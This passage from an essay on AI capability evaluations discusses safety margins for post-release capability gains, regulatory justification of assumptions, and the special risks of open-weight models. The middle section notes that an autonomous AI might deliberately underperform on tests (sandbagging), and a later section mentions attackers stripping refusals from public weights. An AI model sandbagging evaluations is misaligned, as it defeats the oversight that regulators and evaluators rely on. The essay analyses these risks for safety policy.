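A margin of 7 to 13 points would not have covered a rise of 66 points, and a bell curve like the one in the example would have given such a rise almost no probability. The better defence is to do more elicitation before measuring, since a margin based on typical gains makes sense only if the first test was competent. Good scaffolds differ less in their results with recent models, which suggests that competent tests now leave less room for such jumps, at least in coding, though one is still possible.

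Barnett and Thiergart are right that a margin is an estimate, not a true upper bound. But a regulator needs only good reason to think a model is unlikely enough to pass the limit, not proof that it never can. Engineers build bridges on the same basis, although they can draw on the record of many earlier bridges. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart object that AI forecasters have no such record and may see too few generations of models to build one before models become dangerous.

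METR's guidelines suggest a way to start a record of whether margins for later gains are sufficient. Evaluators declare that their margin is wide enough, and another team later tries to beat the projected score. A few dozen such checks would show whether margins are usually adequate, but they would reveal much less about rare large jumps, which regulators most need to know about.

The lower-bound argument is strongest for AI systems that might pursue harmful aims of their own. To judge the risk of human misuse, evaluators only have to find the abilities that attackers could find, and evaluators can have advantages such as versions of the model without safety training. An AI system acting on its own might use abilities that no human has brought out. It might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A margin based on human engineers' past gains does not cover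 either possibility.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, with review by outside experts. This would improve a fixed margin, a re-testing schedule or a forecast. They also want regulators to halt development if the justifications are inadequate. They think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, so that rule would stop much of today's most advanced work. A regulator would need to accept that consequence before adopting the rule.

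### Models with public weights

Open-weight models are the hardest to judge because the developer cannot take back downloaded copies. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can limit access when a later test finds a new danger. The EU code lists withdrawal and recall among its responses, but once the weights are public these can do little more than stop official downloads. Re-testing can still warn potential victims, who may then have time to fix their software.

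The margin therefore has to cover every later gain. If the example model kept improving by a point a month, it would gain 60 points in five years, compared with the 8 points the margin had to cover under a six-month testing schedule. Improvement would probably slow down long before then, but the developer has to decide without knowing when it will.

Outsiders also choose the enhancements, and they can remove refusals, fine-tune the model on their own data and combine it with tools the developer never tested. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a team of testers may be able to match a lone attacker, but not the entire machine-learning research community over several years. Evaluators also lose their advantage, because attackers with the weights can use almost the same methods. Theft of the weights creates the same problem, so a closed model's margin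 is adequate only if the developer can keep them secure.

Even a worst-case test like OpenAI's with gpt-oss-120b can use only the methods available at the time. A developer can learn more by offering a model on its own servers before publishing the weights, a safeguard the EU code suggests. During the delay, users would discover better scaffolds and the developer could try new kinds of fine-tuning. The remaining gains would still be uncertain, but the developer could estimate them from the rate of improvement measured so far.

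Developers can also compare a model with those already available, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b and o3. If attackers can already get a better model, the new release may add little risk. This comparison is less reassuring when the better model runs on a company's servers, because the company can monitor its use and withdraw the model. The comparison can also mislead when many developers make it in turn. If each new open model scores 3 points higher than the last, seven releases will take the best score from 40 to 61, past the limit, without any single release appearing to add much.
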